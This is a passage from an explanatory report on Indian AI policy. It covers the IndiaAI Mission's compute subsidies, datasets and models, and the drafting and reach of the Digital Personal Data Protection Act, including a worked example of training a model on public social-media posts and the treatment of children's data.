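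To address this, the government let suppliers sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. It also changed the terms of its latest bidding round, for 10,000 GPUs, so that it would buy five years of computing time from the winners and pass it on to start-ups and researchers as they applied. This change protects suppliers but moves the risk of idle chips to taxpayers.

Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get enough chips, memory and power. Both accounts could be true if the subsidised pool has the wrong chips for these companies or if applying takes too long, but neither explanation is established.

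The government has also ordered a computer of its own, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops, for a state data centre in Delhi. If the government measures capacity the way MeitY did for AIRAWAT, the new computer is roughly equal to the expansion the ministry was planning in May 2023, but in a different city and more than three years later.

AIKosh, the dataset platform, had more than 5,500 datasets by December 2025, up from 3,000 in an October edition of the Press Information Bureau's factsheet. Its 11,000 registered users had made 26,000 downloads, an average of fewer than five per dataset. In July 2026, Vaishnaw was still looking for ways to give developers better Indian data, and proposed a trial "data trust" at IIT Hyderabad to host datasets under clear rules of use, according to Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026).

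The Mission's most visible products are Indian AI models. The government has chosen 20 proposals for support, 12 for large models and eight for small ones, and lets the developers keep the intellectual property. The models released include Sarvam AI's two models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, Gnani.AI's speech model, Avataar AI's video generator and BharatGen's family of multilingual models. The government says that some of them beat leading foreign models on tests in Indian languages, especially tests of document understanding. Doing well in Indian languages is a narrower goal than matching the best models overall, and a sensible one for companies with far less money.

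Other pillars have moved slowly. By July 2026 the government had awarded 686 of a planned 13,500 fellowships. By August it had put 20 AI tools into use in public bodies and listed 762 further government problems that AI might solve, but had no timetable for them, according to EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026). The best-known start-up scheme helps ten companies expand into Europe, which is far short of producing a hundred unicorns.

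In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, the physicist Nishant Sahdev (2026) argues that the Mission has its priorities wrong. He cites an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, which found that over 40 per cent of the budget goes to computing. Sahdev argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, while the data that only India can collect is disappearing as old people die and small languages lose their speakers. He would keep the GPU subsidy but spend any additional money on recording speech and digitising archives. He also reports that the Mission used only about 800 crore of the 2,000 crore rupees budgeted for the previous year, and that its next allocation was about 1,000 crore.

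The idle GPUs support his view that computing did not need more funding. His claim that the world will supply it cheaply looks weaker after the shortages that companies reported in October, since a long-term fall in prices does little to help a start-up that cannot get chips this year. His case for data is stronger, and is relevant to the data office that the Mission left out.

The government is not known to have replied directly to Sahdev. Two days after his article appeared, Minister of State Jitin Prasada gave Parliament the Mission's totals for models, projects and GPU hours, and said its purpose was to strengthen India's computing infrastructure, foundation models and advanced research.

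## Data protection and the regulation of AI, 2022–23

Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, Sharma's last month as Secretary. The Act determines much of what personal data a company can use to train a model in India. Parliament passed no law on AI during his tenure, and when he retired the ministry had presented its plans for regulating AI only in speeches and slides.

### From the 2019 bill to the Act

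India had been working towards a data protection law since 2017, when the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right. The government introduced a bill in December 2019, and a joint committee of Parliament spent two years on it. The committee wanted the law to cover non-personal data too, meaning data that does not identify anyone, such as rainfall figures or medical records stripped of names. The government withdrew the bill on 3 August 2022, three months after Sharma took charge.

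Minister of State Rajeev Chandrasekhar explained the decision the next day in an interview, Das Gupta and Lele's *We had two options* (2022). He said the joint committee's many recommendations had made the bill too complex and would have burdened start-ups with compliance. The government would instead write a privacy law, an update of the Information Technology Act of 2000 (IT Act), a data governance policy and cybersecurity rules. It would leave non-personal data to the data governance policy. Chandrasekhar called this data "the raw material for AI" and argued that growth would suffer if the government had "a regulator sit on top of" it.

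The argument is reasonable for rainfall figures, where little privacy is at stake, but weaker for anonymised medical records, because someone who combines several datasets can sometimes identify the patients. Chandrasekhar also relied on the data governance policy, but the IndiaAI Mission later left out the data office meant to implement it.

MeitY published a new draft data protection bill on 18 November 2022. The 2019 bill would have created a Data Protection Authority to write detailed rules and supervise the whole economy. The new draft replaced it with a Data Protection Board, which would hear complaints, order companies to deal with data breaches and impose fines. In *Resisting the Leviathan*, a commentary for Carnegie India, Burman (2022) welcomed the change. He argued that the European Union already had almost three decades of privacy law when it adopted its General Data Protection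 Regulation, while an Indian authority would have had to regulate every sector with no experience or case law. He expected the Board to develop standards gradually through its decisions.

That makes the Board's independence very important, as Burman acknowledged. Its members were to serve for only two years and could be reappointed. PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* (2023), a briefing for members of Parliament, says this might give the government influence over them.

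The ministry reported 21,666 public comments on the draft and responses from 45 ministries and departments. It then dropped "deemed consent", under which the law would have treated people as having agreed to many kinds of processing, and substituted a narrower list of "legitimate uses" that need no consent. The new list still included government services.

*Citizens' Data Security and Privacy* (Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, 2023) supported the new approach, but some committee members objected that the bill had not been referred to them, and one, John Brittas, submitted a dissent note. The committee presented the report on 1 August 2023. The government introduced the bill that week, and Parliament passed it within days.

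### Training a model on public posts

Suppose a company in Bengaluru trains a language model on posts from a social network. One user, Meera, has written publicly under her own name about her diabetes.

The DPDP Act normally requires a company to get people's consent and to tell them what data it wants and why. The company may take only the data it needs for that purpose, and people can withdraw their consent at any time. A ministry official gave the committee the example of a lender that asks for a borrower's phone contacts. The lender breaks the law even if the borrower agrees, because it does not need the contacts to assess the loan.

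None of this protects Meera's own posts, because the Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. The company can copy her posts without telling her, and she cannot use the Act to make it erase them.

If Meera's cousin writes publicly about Meera's diabetes, the exclusion for public data does not apply, because Meera did not publish the information herself. The company needs her consent or a legitimate use, and none of the legitimate uses obviously covers training a commercial model. The same is true of posts leaked from a private account. Software that collects millions of posts cannot reliably tell who made the information public, so a company that relies on the exclusion will probably collect protected data as well.

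The company might then claim the research exemption, which applies if it follows government standards and nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. Training the model might qualify, but using Meera's data to decide whether to sell her health insurance would not.

In a written reply to the committee, MeitY presented both provisions as good for AI. It said the research exemption could address "any concerns regarding data availability for AI research", and the exclusion for public data would provide "sizeable volumes" of material. The reply did not settle whether a company building a product is doing research. The government can also exempt chosen start-ups from some duties, including giving notice.

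Government bodies have the most freedom. The central government can exempt its agencies from the whole Act on grounds such as national security and public order. Public bodies can also provide benefits and services using data they already hold, without fresh consent, and need not delete the data afterwards. PRS Legislative Research warned that an agency could combine such records into a "360-degree profile" of citizens for surveillance.

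While the 2022 draft was open for comment, Chandrasekhar defended its exemptions. He said the government would get access to personal data only in exceptional circumstances, such as threats to national security, pandemics and natural disasters, according to Scroll's *Government won’t be able to violate citizens’ privacy under Data Protection Bill* (2022). The provisions are much broader and also cover public order and routine welfare payments. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which welcomed most of the bill, thought officials might misuse the exemptions and asked for a mechanism to keep them rare.

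The 2022 and 2023 data protection bills did little for people harmed by AI systems. The 2019 bill had let victims seek compensation from the company responsible, and its definition of harm had included discriminatory treatment and unexpected surveillance. The 2022 draft's shorter definition left out both, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* (2022). The 2023 bill did not regulate harm, and it repealed the section of the IT Act that provided compensation for careless handling of sensitive data. The ministry said that victims could sue in the civil courts.

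### Children's data

Human Rights Watch's *Protect Children in the Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* (2022) is a detailed objection to the draft. Hye Jung Han, a researcher there, sent it as a letter to the cabinet minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, on 9 December 2022 and copied in Sharma, Chandrasekhar and the ministry's additional secretary, Amit Agrawal.

Han objected mainly that the draft had dropped a duty to process children's data in their best interests. The draft instead prohibited processing likely to cause harm, defined as bodily harm, identity theft, harassment or significant loss. She argued that this definition missed harms that are hard to trace or that appear only years later.

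She also argued that consent is often meaningless for a child. Her example was Diksha, the education ministry's app for online classes during the pandemic. Some states set teachers quotas for getting pupils to download it. Human Rights Watch found that Diksha could collect children's precise location and sent their personal data to Google for advertising. Pupils could not refuse, because they had no other way to attend school.

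The DPDP Act met some of her requests in part.

| Human Rights Watch's request | The DPDP Act |
|---|---|
| Restore the duty to act in the child's best interests | Not restored; the Act bans processing likely to have a "detrimental effect" on a child's well-being, but does not define the term |
| Seek consent from children themselves when they are mature enough | Parents consent for everyone under 18, though the government can lower the age for services it considers safe |
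| Let children have their data erased on request | Granted, but not against government bodies |
| Give children's data the strongest protection by default | No such duty, but a ban on tracking, behavioural monitoring and targeted advertising aimed at children |
| Remove the government's power to grant exemptions | Kept |

Diksha shows how limited these concessions are. Because the government runs it, pupils cannot use the Act to have their data erased, and the government can exempt it from the ban on tracking. The exclusion for public data also covers children's data, so a company can train a model on a 14-year-old's public posts without asking the parents.

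### Sharma's own statements

Two days after Han wrote her letter, Sharma spoke at the close of the India Internet Governance Forum (2022) in New Delhi. He said that India had to make laws to ensure "privacy, protection, safety, and security for our citizens and their data", while making sure that industry and the economy grew. He invited comments on the draft bill before the deadline, then 17 December. The speech is his clearest known statement on data protection. It matches the ministry's position, and he did not say which aim should take priority when they conflict.

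Sharma had begun by joking that he would not say much about internet governance with his minister in the room. He explained that officials receive talking points from their staff, and "sometimes both of us end up taking the same set".

Later in the session, Chandrasekhar predicted that the bill's penalties would cause "deep decisive behavioral changes" in how platforms treat personal data, and announced a Digital India Act to replace the IT Act. Sharma had not mentioned the proposed act or AI, although he had praised Bhashini, the government's language translation project.

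The United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Addis Ababa, less than two weeks earlier, had been a more promising occasion. The IGF (2022) programme lists Sharma as a panellist in a high-level session on digital trust and security, but he probably did not take part. The moderator does not introduce him in the captions from IGF (2022), and no remark appears under his name, though the captions carry a warning that they may be incomplete.

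Sharma did contribute to the forum's Leadership Panel, a UN expert group. Vint Cerf, the internet pioneer and a fellow member, told the New Delhi meeting that Sharma had been the first to submit a written contribution. That contribution is not known to be public. In September 2022 Sharma also opened a workshop on trust in the internet and spoke of the "transformative power of digital connectivity", according to GFCE's *Increasing Justified Trust in the use of the Internet in India* (2022).

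Sharma headed the ministry's delegation when the parliamentary committee took evidence on 2 December 2022 and 15 June 2023. The committee's report attributes the officials' answers only to "representatives of the Ministry", so the remark about phone contacts could be his, Agrawal's or someone else's. The written reply on AI has no named author either. Sharma is not known to have made any statement on responsible AI or the Digital India Act.

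### Did the government change its mind on AI?

Ministers' statements in 2023 seemed inconsistent. On 9 March Chandrasekhar presented the proposed Digital India Act in Bengaluru. His slides, published as Digital India Dialogues' *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), described the IT Act as a product of the internet's early days, before social media and modern online shopping. ThePrint reported that he wanted a law covering online safety, accountability and new technologies that the government could update through rules. The plan also referred to "regulation of high-risk AI systems".

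In April the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". In June Chandrasekhar said that the government would regulate AI, as it would other new technologies, to prevent "user harm".

In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for Carnegie India, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) conclude that the government has "oscillated" since 2022 between a hands-off approach and a more interventionist one. They held anonymous interviews with 17 people, including senior officials, and attribute the inconsistency to disagreements within the government.

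The finding fits Sharma's period only loosely. The April statement ruled out a law to control the growth of AI, while Chandrasekhar's proposals concerned harm to users and would have been part of a general internet law. The two positions are compatible, and a senior MeitY official later combined them, saying the government wanted to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology. The statements still gave companies little idea of what to expect. But the ministry had issued no binding rule on AI by the time Sharma retired, so there was no actual policy to reverse.

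The government reversed course in March 2024, under Sharma's successor, S. Krishnan. It issued an advisory that told companies, with immediate effect, to get its permission before deploying certain AI models in India and to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. After sharp criticism, the government replaced the advisory. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that another agency had influenced the original and that it was not MeitY's idea. The ministry had an interest in saying so, but another official complained to them that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks of AI, which supports their account of a divided government.

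Chandrasekhar's plan to regulate user harm depended on the Digital India Act, since the DPDP Act did not deal with harm. In June 2023 officials told the parliamentary committee that they were drafting the new law and hoped to present it very soon. By November 2024 the ministry was considering amendments to the IT Act instead, because they would take less time.

### The law in late 2026

The DPDP Act is still not fully in force. In November 2025, more than two years after Parliament passed the Act, MeitY issued the rules needed to apply it. The provisions setting up the Data Protection Board took effect at once, but under the rules most duties on companies, including obtaining consent, begin in May 2027. Until then, the Act does not require the Bengaluru company to ask Meera about her cousin's post.

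The ministry also published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. They recommend against a separate AI law for now and rely on voluntary measures and existing laws, amended where they fall short. Krishnan said at the launch that the ministry would use existing legislation wherever possible. This cautious choice was in line with opinion across government, industry and civil society, where Mohanty and Sahu had found broad agreement a year earlier that India did not yet need a comprehensive AI law.

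Existing laws do not always fit AI, however. The IT Act classifies online services as either intermediaries, which carry other people's content, or publishers. A lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that generative AI may be neither, which would leave it unclear who is responsible for what a chatbot writes. The guidelines also list training models on public personal data as a question that still needs study, although the ministry had presented the exclusion for such data to Parliament in 2023 as a benefit for AI research.
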